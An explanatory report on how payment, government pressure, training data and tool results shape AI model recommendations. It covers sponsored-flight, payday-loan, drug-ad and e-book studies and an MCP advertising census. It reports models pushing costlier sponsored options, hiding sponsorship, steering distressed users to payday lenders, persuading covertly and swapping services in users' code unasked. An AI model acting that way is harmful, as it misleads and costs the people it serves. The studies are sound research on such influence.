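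On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case also covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

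Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that by Anthropic's own account the company builds restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use the model's design to block tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

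On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Department of War's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably take the case.

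The department was in a far stronger position than an ordinary operator because it ran fixed copies of the model on its own systems and, together with cloud providers, tested each new version before approving it. It still said it could not trust the next version, although the California judge observed that its records did not explain why testing would miss hidden biases. The dispute has produced no public example of a hidden bias or backdoor in Claude. The courts disagreed about whether a developer's power to change a model is itself a risk or becomes one only when there is reason to expect misuse, a question that any operator renting a model also faces.

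The designation can also affect recommendations made outside the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that federal contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop if the department tells them to. Replacing Claude with another model would probably change what a contractor's assistant recommends, since models differ widely when given the same choices, as the New York hotel experiment showed. A government can therefore influence recommendations by deciding which models a business may use, without changing the models themselves.

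### State-aligned answers in Chinese models

The Chinese government regulates the content of answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that endangers national security and require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can comply by filtering what users see, training the model differently, or both.

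The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against American ones. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The ratio deserves some caution because the centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and because deciding which narratives counted as misleading required judgement.

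Independent research supports the basic finding. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) collected prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer but other models would. It studied censorship in the model itself, separately from any filter on DeepSeek's website. An operator that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines would still inherit that behaviour.

This is better evidence of outside influence than anything available on investors, because a published rule calls for a certain kind of answer and the models gave that kind of answer in tests. It does not show how much of the difference comes from the rule, since Chinese models may also learn from more text that already reflects official positions. These studies tested political subjects, so they do not show whether the same models favour Chinese hotels, suppliers or software.

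### Data suppliers and raters

A supplier of training text can affect a model through the content and amount of that text. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, but they also pay for some. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. That May, OpenAI signed a licence with the newspaper publisher News Corp. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

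In these deals the developer pays the supplier, so they do not by themselves make a recommendation sponsored, but they may still change what the model recommends. Reddit's users discuss hotels, headphones and software at length, and a model trained on more of those discussions may recommend their favourites. Some licences also let the developer show a publisher's current articles in its answers, and these can influence recommendations even if the model was not trained on them.

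In May 2024, the trade magazine Adweek reported that OpenAI had offered partner publishers "priority placement" in ChatGPT conversations (*Leaked Deck Reveals How OpenAI Is Pitching Publisher Partnerships*). OpenAI said the article contained mischaracterisations and outdated information. Even if the report was accurate, it describes an offer, and nobody appears to have publicly measured how much any licence has changed a model's recommendations. Someone could also plant misleading material where developers are likely to collect training data, and experiments have shown that this can change a model's behaviour.

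The people who rate answers have a more certain effect, because developers train models to produce what raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected the contractors' preferences, and that their own preferences also influenced it because they wrote the contractors' instructions.

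Such instructions can favour a company without naming it. Suppose raters follow a guideline to prefer answers they can verify quickly. A rater can find a large hotel chain in seconds but may need ten minutes to find a family guesthouse, so answers that suggest the chain win more comparisons and the model learns to suggest chains. Nobody has documented this effect. The shift towards Brooks and Hyatt in the brand experiments suggests that preference training can have similar unplanned results, though the raters in those experiments were models.

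### Models that favour particular vendors

Researchers have measured models' preferences for vendors most extensively in programming, where a model often has to choose a company's service to write working code. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in 30 situations where a program might need an outside service, such as speech recognition. The researchers collected more than 600,000 answers across six kinds of coding task and recorded which provider's service each piece of code used.

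The models mostly chose Google and Amazon. In some answers they also replaced a service already in the user's code with one from a provider they favoured, without being asked. This matters more to an operator than a slanted suggestion, because a user can ignore a suggestion but may not notice a replacement inside a long program until a bill arrives.

The study shows the preference but not its cause. Google and Amazon invest in AI developers, but they also run widely used services with a lot of public documentation and example code. A model trained on that material would learn to use those services even if neither company had invested in a developer. Choosing a popular service may also be reasonable, since widely used services are often easier to maintain.

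A preference can also arise where no vendor stands to gain much. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined which programming languages and libraries eight models chose. Python was still the models' most common choice in 58% of cases where a new project was poorly suited to it. Python is free, and a non-profit foundation looks after it. The most likely explanation is the large amount of Python in the training data. A preference for Amazon's cloud could have the same origin, so on its own it is weak evidence that Amazon did anything to cause it.

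### Why influence through training is hard to trace

A tool owner's list arrives as a separate piece of text, which an operator can save and reorder. A training example leaves nothing so convenient. If *w₀* stands for a model's weights before training and *Δₜ* for the adjustment at step *t*, the finished weights are

*w₀* + *Δ₁* + *Δ₂* + … + *Δ_T*.

Each adjustment slightly changes a very large number of weights, and its size and direction depend on all the adjustments before it. An article about Hotel A would have a different effect if the model had been trained on it a month earlier. The finished weights contain only the total of these adjustments, with no part labelled as coming from the article.

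The direct way to measure a supplier's influence is to retrain the model without that supplier's text and compare the recommendations. For a large model this is extremely expensive, and the result can still mislead. Suppose a travel magazine and a guidebook both praise Hotel A, and training on either or both raises its share of recommendations by 10 percentage points. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither had any influence, though removing both would lower Hotel A's share by 10 points. With 100 suppliers, there are 4,950 pairs to test, as well as larger groups.

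Searching the training data for Hotel A's name takes fewer resources, but it finds only influence that mentions Hotel A. This kind of search would have found almost nothing in the brand experiments. If a judge's general taste in answers caused the shift in those experiments, no single example would look suspicious. There would also be no email or contract to find, because the shift could have happened without anyone intending it.

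Developers can at least search their own data and run small training experiments. The travel agency has neither the data nor the weights, so it could not tell whether the model recommended a hotel because of a licensed magazine, a guideline for raters, an owner's request or the hotel's real popularity. Some laws now require summaries of training data, which may show that the magazine was a source but not whether it affected the recommendation.

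## Advertising and commissions: how payment changes recommendations

Outsiders cannot retrain a developer's model to find out what an investor or a magazine changed. Payment to promote a particular product is easier to study, because a researcher can show a finished model a sponsor's name or advertisement and count what it recommends. Research teams published several such experiments in 2026, on flights, loans, prescription drugs and books. They built the assistants and chose the sponsors themselves, so the experiments show how payment can change recommendations, but not how often it does so in products on sale.

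### Where payment can enter

Suppose Hotel A would pay for more bookings through the travel agency's assistant. It could buy an advertisement that appears beside the answer, or pay the agency to put an instruction in the system prompt. It could pay the tool owner for a higher place in the list that the model reads. It could pay to have a sentence about its rooftop bar written into the answer. A developer that earned a share of each booking could also train the model by rewarding answers that lead to paid bookings, which would build a preference for paying hotels into the weights.

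| Where payment enters | What it buys | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate advertising slot | A labelled advertisement beside the answer | ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews |
| System prompt | An instruction to favour sponsors | Any operator can do it, but outsiders seldom see it |
| Order of options | A higher place in the list | Standard in online shops and shopping search |
| Wording of the answer | A mention of the product in the reply | Researchers have studied how to price it |
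| Training | A higher reward for answers that earn money | No well-documented public example |

A travel agency knows what instructions it wrote for its assistant, but it may not know about any that a host added. Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com all offer assistants that help customers choose among the trips they sell. Outsiders normally cannot read these assistants' system prompts, so they cannot tell whether any of the assistants favours sponsors. Advertisements can also reach a model through tool results.

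### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to bring advertisements to ChatGPT, and its pilot reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. Companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026).

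In its announcement, OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately, with a label. It also said it would keep them away from conversations about health and politics. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising. That commitment applies to Anthropic's own assistant, so a travel website that uses Claude can still instruct it to favour sponsors. Researchers have tested how Claude responds to such an instruction.

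OpenAI's promise is technically easy to keep if the advertisement has its own slot. The company can choose the advertisement after the model has finished its answer, so the advertisement does not affect the answer. This separation would fail if the advertisement's text entered the model's input, perhaps because the user asked a follow-up question about it. It could also weaken over time if the company trained its models to encourage the kinds of conversation that attract advertisers, even if no advertiser had paid for a particular answer.

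Outsiders cannot easily check the promise. They could compare accounts that show advertisements with accounts that do not, but the two may use different models. OpenAI could run a better test by switching advertisements off for a random group of users and counting how often each group's answers recommended an advertiser. If advertising raised an advertiser's share of recommendations from 10% to 11%, each group would need about 15,000 relevant answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The test would still miss any effect of advertising on training, because both groups would use the same weights. No outsider appears to have had the access needed to run it.

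### A flight assistant with sponsors

The model reads the system prompt before it answers, so an instruction there has no such separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could recommend one of two flights. In the system prompt, the researchers named three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and suggested that the model favour them, which left it free to recommend the other flight.

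The abstract describes the sponsored flight as "almost twice as expensive", but the gap is larger in the appendix, where the sponsored flight costs $1,200 to $1,500 and the other costs $500 to $699. On average, the sponsored ticket costs more than twice as much. A customer who bought it would typically pay about $750 extra, while a 10% commission would bring the website about $135.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. The researchers recorded whether the assistant brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it said the airline was a sponsor.

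| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

These figures are averages across the conditions Wu and colleagues tested. Their abstract sometimes gives the result for a single condition instead, such as GPT-5.1 bringing up the sponsored flight 94% of the time. Their text gives Claude 4.5 Opus's rate as 28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones, but the detailed results range from 56% to 90%.

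Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time on average, but almost never when it reasoned before answering. It must therefore have recommended that flight more than half the time when it answered directly. An operator that turned reasoning off to save money could get quite different recommendations from the same model.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models chose the more expensive flight when the prompt mentioned no sponsors, so the percentages do not exactly measure the payment's influence. That rate was probably low, because the airlines took turns as sponsors, the flights were otherwise similar, and a high price sharply reduced a hotel's chances in the earlier experiments. The instruction therefore probably accounts for most of Grok's 83%. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

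### Richer and poorer customers

The prompt described some customers as neurosurgeons, senior lawyers or technology executives, and others as fast-food workers, warehouse staff or single parents. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 65% and 8%. The paper's introduction gives 74% and 27% instead, but these do not fit the model's average of 37% or the 57-point gap reported elsewhere. Grok-4.1 Fast made little distinction between the two groups and recommended the sponsored flight to 80% of poorer customers.

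Most of the richer customers were travelling for a holiday, a concert or time with friends, while most of the poorer ones were travelling because of a family or housing emergency. The models may have responded partly to the emergency, so income may not explain the whole gap.

A follow-up experiment varied the customer's money directly, from $400 to $200,000, and set the website's commission at 1%, 10% or 20%. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to the customer and to the company. They assumed that a price *c* matters less to a customer with more wealth *w*, and wrote the customer's benefit from a flight as *V* − *c*/*w*, where *V* is the value of the trip. The company's benefit is *B* + *rc*, where *B* is its usual profit and *r* is the commission rate. *V* and *B* are roughly the same for both flights and cancel out. The other airline pays no commission, so the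 probability of recommending the sponsored flight is

σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ),

where *c*ₛ is the sponsored price, *c*ₙ is the other price, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A higher α means that the model leans more towards the sponsor from the start. A higher β means that it gives more weight to the customer's cost, and a higher γ means that it gives more weight to the company's commission.

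If two tickets cost $600 and $1,350, the term weighted by β is −750/5,000, or −0.15, for a customer with $5,000. For a customer with $50,000, it is −0.015, so the price difference counts a tenth as much. The term weighted by γ is $13.50 at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%. The researchers rescaled both terms before estimating the weights so they could compare β with γ.

Most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the size of the commission. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning had 0.81 and 0.35. A model like Gemini 3 Pro would treat a sponsor that pays a 1% commission nearly the same as one that pays 20%, if the system prompt favours both equally.

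When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored one in 21.4% of trials on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, did so in 82.3%.

An operator might try to protect its customers by adding another line to the prompt. The researchers tested this by keeping the sponsors in place and adding an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though the rate often didn't fall to zero. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini the rate rose, often to more than 90%. An operator that added such a line without testing it could therefore increase sponsored recommendations.

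### Undisclosed sponsorship and payday loans

Disclosure followed a different pattern from promotion. Grok-4.1 Fast always brought up the sponsored flight and described it more favourably than the customer's own choice 96% of the time, but it disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other four models in the table. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A buyer who chose a model because it rarely promotes sponsors might therefore get one that also seldom discloses sponsorship.

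The system prompt told the models neither to reveal nor to hide the sponsorship, so Wu and colleagues' word for these omissions, "concealment", should not be taken to imply a plan. The researchers also detected no false claims by the models about either flight. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always gave the price.

In another test, users asked for help with a math problem while the system prompt listed three study services as sponsors. Every model attempted the problem, but several also recommended a service that the user no longer needed. Grok-4.1 Fast did this in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

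GPT-5.1 behaved very differently when the sponsor was a payday lender, a firm that makes short-term loans at very high cost. Users described problems such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to afford insulin for a younger brother. The system prompt instructed the model to promote two lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit, which gave it a reason to leave them out. Claude 4.5 Opus left them out of at least 99% of its answers, but the other nine models tested recommended them more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 100% of the time with minimal reasoning.

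These experiments show how a model may respond once a business writes such an instruction, but not how many businesses write one. A real booking site would also offer more than two flights, and its customers could ask questions before paying. The researchers used only prompts, so they did not test models that a developer had trained to favor sponsors.

### An attempt to repeat the flight experiment

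Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on twelve models and published the results in May 2026. Ten of the models had published weights, and the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among the original 23.

The main result held, with the ten open models recommending the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average and OpenAI's two models 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers. Each model had only 100 trials in the main flight test, so the margin of error for a single model can be as much as 10 points.

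Maier and colleagues first got some badly wrong results, and the original paper's description would not have helped them avoid the errors. Both teams used a second model as a judge to label answers. Maier and colleagues initially set their judge's output limit too low. One judge model used the whole limit on hidden reasoning and returned no label, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. After they fixed the problem, the measured rate with the same judge was 65%.

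In the second failure, some models returned their answers in a different data field from the one the software read, so the software saved a blank and had nothing to judge. In the third, the judge could see the model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure to the customer, so the rate of undisclosed sponsorship appeared to be only 3%. A travel agency that made the first or third mistake in its own tests could easily conclude that it had no problem.

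The choice of judge mattered even after these repairs. Three judge models read the same 1,000 replies from the open models and put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about disclosure. One found undisclosed sponsorship in 5% of the replies, and the other two found it in 33% and 34%. Wu and colleagues used only GPT-4o to judge disclosure, so the last column of the table is less certain than the others.

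The two studies agree less closely than they appear to on the starting preference for sponsors, the α in the formula. Maier and colleagues report 0.81 for GPT-3.5, close to the original 0.86, but they seem to have compared figures on different scales. The original figure is apparently already a probability, and 0.81 converts to a probability of 0.69.

Their test of wealth and commission on GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret. A customer with $500 received the sponsored recommendation 10 to 15% of the time, compared with about 70% for a customer with $5,000 and around 90% for one with $200,000. Most of the increase therefore came once the customer could afford the more expensive ticket. At any level of wealth, raising the commission from 1% to 10% or 20% changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points.

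### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the sponsor instruction in place.

| The user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
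| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best, which explains the paper's title. It asked the model for a table and told it to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone worked almost as well for the open models, so the experiment cannot show how much the table contributed. A customer who wants a quiet hotel near the metro has no single rule like this to give. Seeing the options side by side might still help her, but nobody has shown that a table alone would remove the sponsor's advantage.

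The researchers conclude that a user can do more with a short request than an operator can by rewriting the system prompt. On GPT-4o, an operator instruction to act only for the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while a user's request for a table reduced them to zero. But the comparison is uneven because the operator's instruction did not mention price. An operator could write "pick the cheapest acceptable flight" in the system prompt, but the researchers did not test that.

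In the payday loan trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender all 200 times, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues treat these loans as an exception, arguing that requests for comparison cannot help because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around. They did not test this, since they tried the four requests only on flights. If a user asked for a table of ways to cover the rent, the model might well put a payment plan from the landlord above the loan.

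The loan figures may also be too high. The software counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans could count as promotion. The researchers checked 30 random replies and estimated that this error affected fewer than 2% of cases, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none had contained the error, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Correcting for that rate would not change the finding that most models promote the lenders, but the "all 200" figure might fall.

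### Drug advertisements beside a medical question

The flight assistants had an instruction to favour sponsors. A team led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether an advertisement could influence a model without such an instruction. Their paper, "Ad-verse Effects", appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each model received the same case and treatment options with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a post on a French medical blog, reports that in the main experiment the model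 had to choose one of four drugs for a patient, and that the advertisement described a product without asking the model to recommend it.

Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four combinations of model and case, the advertisement raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

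The effect varied widely between developers' models. The French post reports increases of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The average of 13 points describes few of the models well, so an operator would need the result for the model it uses.

The advertisements mostly changed the choice among medically acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring for patients' safety but makes the influence harder to detect. A hospital that checked each answer against clinical guidelines could approve every one and still miss the advertiser's effect. The travel agency has the same difficulty when several hotels meet a customer's conditions.

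The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation contained 52.7% of the advertisement's claims on average, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. This suggests that the models used the advertisement, but it does not prove that they copied it, because a drug's advertisement lists its main benefits and anyone explaining a choice of that drug would probably mention some of them.

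The experiment placed one advertisement in the model's input, directly before one question. OpenAI, by contrast, announced a separate slot for advertisements in ChatGPT and said it would keep them away from health conversations. The results do not contradict the company's promise, but they show why keeping it depends on keeping advertisements out of the input. The advertisement had an effect even though it was labeled and came with no instruction.

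The researchers did not measure whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. There is little evidence from products that patients already use. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of the field, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed systematic commercial steering.

Omar and Nadkarni's team recommends testing systems with and without promotional material. The travel agency could run this test on a slogan for Hotel A in the tool's list, but not on an advertisement that a host inserted where the agency could not see it.

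### How people respond to a persuasive assistant

A changed recommendation affects a customer only if she acts on it. Salvi and colleagues tested whether people do in a study of 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The software randomly designated one in five books as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

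Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the assistant showed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. The remaining versions were instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these labelled the sponsored books and warned participants beforehand, and another was instructed to hide its intent.

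| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. With the openly persuasive assistant, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

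When only the order of the books changed, results did not differ significantly between the conversation and the search page. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over the assistant that only placed those books first. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, whereas models given only a suggestion to favour an airline had varied greatly. A firm instruction may reduce such differences.

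The assistants persuaded readers partly by raising doubts about books that were not sponsored, or by describing them briefly and flatly. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where the assistant did more of this. However, the researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so a reader's preferences might have affected both the assistant's wording and the final choice. The assistants rarely made outright false claims.

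Labels helped people notice the promotion more than they helped them resist it. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the sample sizes, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may still have had an effect. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. The labelled version ran in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the two groups of participants may have affected the comparison.

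Labelling a product as sponsored does not correct an unfairly dull description of the product next to it. In this experiment, the assistant used almost the same persuasive techniques with the label as without it. In some conversations, it presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers suggest, but did not test, separating recommendations from commercial goals, checking system prompts independently, or limiting the techniques that shopping assistants may use.

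The participants do not seem to have received worse books. Before they learned about the sponsors, they could exchange their book for $1, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasive groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a reader as any other. A paying advertiser could promote a worse or more expensive product, as in the flight experiment, and the customer might then lose more.

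The books were also cheap, and participants chose them in a single session without spending their own money. The travel agency's customers might compare hotels more carefully, or might trust an assistant that had served them well before. The experiment shows that a persuasive assistant can redirect choices on a large scale, but the 61.2% figure does not predict what would happen with hotel bookings.

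The assistants' wording did change measurably when they were told to persuade. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, or 29 words longer when they were also told to hide their intent. Without an instruction to persuade, they described sponsored and other books in nearly the same way. The travel agency could count the words about each hotel in its own logs. But if it did not know which hotels had paid, it could not tell whether a long description reflected a commission or a hotel with more to describe.

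## Paid and optimised content that arrives through tools and web search

The travel agency could tell paid descriptions from unpaid ones if the tool owner marked which hotels pay it. Tool owners seldom do this clearly, and even a clear mark can disappear before the customer reads the answer. The model also receives text from web pages whose owners paid nobody but wrote the pages with models in mind.

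### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to outside services. An assistant that supports MCP can use any service that also supports it, so the agency does not need custom software for each service it connects.

A tool owner provides an MCP server, a program that answers requests in this format. When the assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs, such as a city and two dates. The agency's own software, called the client, passes this list to the model, sends the model's tool calls to the server and returns the replies. Some servers run on the tool owner's machines, while others are packages that people download and run themselves.

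A tool's owner writes the description that the model reads before choosing the tool and the results it reads afterwards, and can put advertising in either.

### One hotel link, from server to answer

In the Lisbon example, suppose Hotel A costs €170 a night and pays the tool owner 5% of each booking made through the owner's link. The server finds the hotel and replaces the ordinary link with one on the tool owner's domain, which records the click and forwards the customer. The tool owner may put the word "Sponsored" in a separate data field or in the hotel's description, or leave it out.

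The reply then reaches the agency's client software. If the agency's engineers wrote it to keep only each hotel's name, price and link, it drops any label stored in a separate field. Otherwise the model receives the label as text. The model has to turn six hotels into a two-sentence answer, and a label designed for one row of a list doesn't fit easily into a sentence, so the model may omit or reword it. The agency's website shows the answer above a "Book" button. The customer clicks and pays €340 for two nights, and the tool owner receives €17.

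*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) traces real advertisements as far as the server's reply. It leaves for future work how often an advertisement's label still appears in the answer. ChatGPT's own advertisements avoid this problem because OpenAI keeps them separate from the answer, as an audit cited in the paper confirmed.

### How common advertising is in tool results

No complete list of MCP servers exists, so Pouryousef and colleagues compiled their own from public sources in November 2026. They searched software registries, security certificate logs, 41 server directories, configuration files on GitHub and the documentation of advertising networks that target AI agents. They found 332,130 addresses and sent each one MCP's standard opening message. Of these, 101,363 replied and listed their tools without requiring a password.

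The researchers then called about 355,000 tools that appeared only to read information, using questions a language model had written for each tool. Software flagged possible advertisements, such as results with a sponsored label or an affiliate code, which credits a sale to whoever sent the customer. Language models checked all the strongest cases and samples of the rest, independently of one another.

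The researchers confirmed signs of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Of these, 226 returned advertisements in their results, and the others only mentioned advertising in their descriptions or similar text. Allowing for unchecked cases, they estimated that about 496 servers return advertisements. Only 52 of 122,656 downloadable packages returned advertisements by default.

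Tool owners, which the paper calls "operators", inserted most of the advertisements whose source the researchers could identify. After removing duplicates, the researchers attributed 2,807 of 5,163 advertisements to tool owners and 205 to other parties. They could not identify who had inserted the remaining 41.7%. A redirect on a tool owner's domain is easy to recognise, so the method probably identifies tool owners more readily than other parties, and advertising networks may account for some of the unknown cases. Even so, only ten servers mentioned any of the 173 networks the researchers found that sell advertising for AI agents, whether in their descriptions or other metadata.

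Most of the advertisements traced to tool owners were affiliate links. An affiliate link doesn't necessarily influence the recommendation, because the hotel might have appeared in the same position anyway, but it gives the tool owner a reason to rank paying hotels higher. The researchers could not tell how often tool owners do this, because they could see the links but not the ranking rules.

The advertisements also depended on the question. The researchers measured overlap as the number of advertisements two replies shared, divided by the number of distinct advertisements across both replies. For 137 tools, repeating a question gave an overlap of 0.93. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and asking to buy something on the same topic lowered it by 0.38. An agency that tested its tool with "hotels in Lisbon" could therefore miss advertisements that appear when a customer asks to book a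 hotel there.

The 0.57% figure may understate the agency's exposure to advertising. If the agency connected ten of these servers at random, the chance that at least one showed signs of advertising would be about 6%. But it would choose travel services, and Expedia was one of the destinations the researchers could identify from the links. The percentage also counts a server that nobody uses the same as one that handles a million searches a day.

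The census also gives only a lower bound. Another 159,724 endpoints required credentials, and a commercial hotel search that the agency pays for would probably be among them. Two of the largest directories blocked the researchers' software, and a single set of test questions could not trigger every advertisement.

### What the advertisements disclose

Drawing on European and American advertising rules, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for five kinds of information in 6,499 advertisements, this time counting repeats.

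| Information | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason this advertisement was selected | 5.5% |

No advertisement had all five disclosure features, and 42.2% had none. Advertisements that used separate data fields for disclosure had three of the five on average, compared with about one for those that put a marker in the text. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a separate field as both a label and a separation from unpaid results.

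Most of the links (64.9%) hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the tool owner's own domain. Finding out where such a link leads means opening it, which may register as a click and cost an advertiser money. Ordinary ad-blocking software would not help much, because the main public blocklist for advertising matched only 4.5% of the links.

Advertising in MCP results therefore seems uncommon, at least on public servers, but an operator that does receive it will usually not be told. In about nine cases out of ten, the advertising has no explicit label even before it reaches the client or the model, so the absence of labels in an operator's logs is not evidence that nobody is paying.

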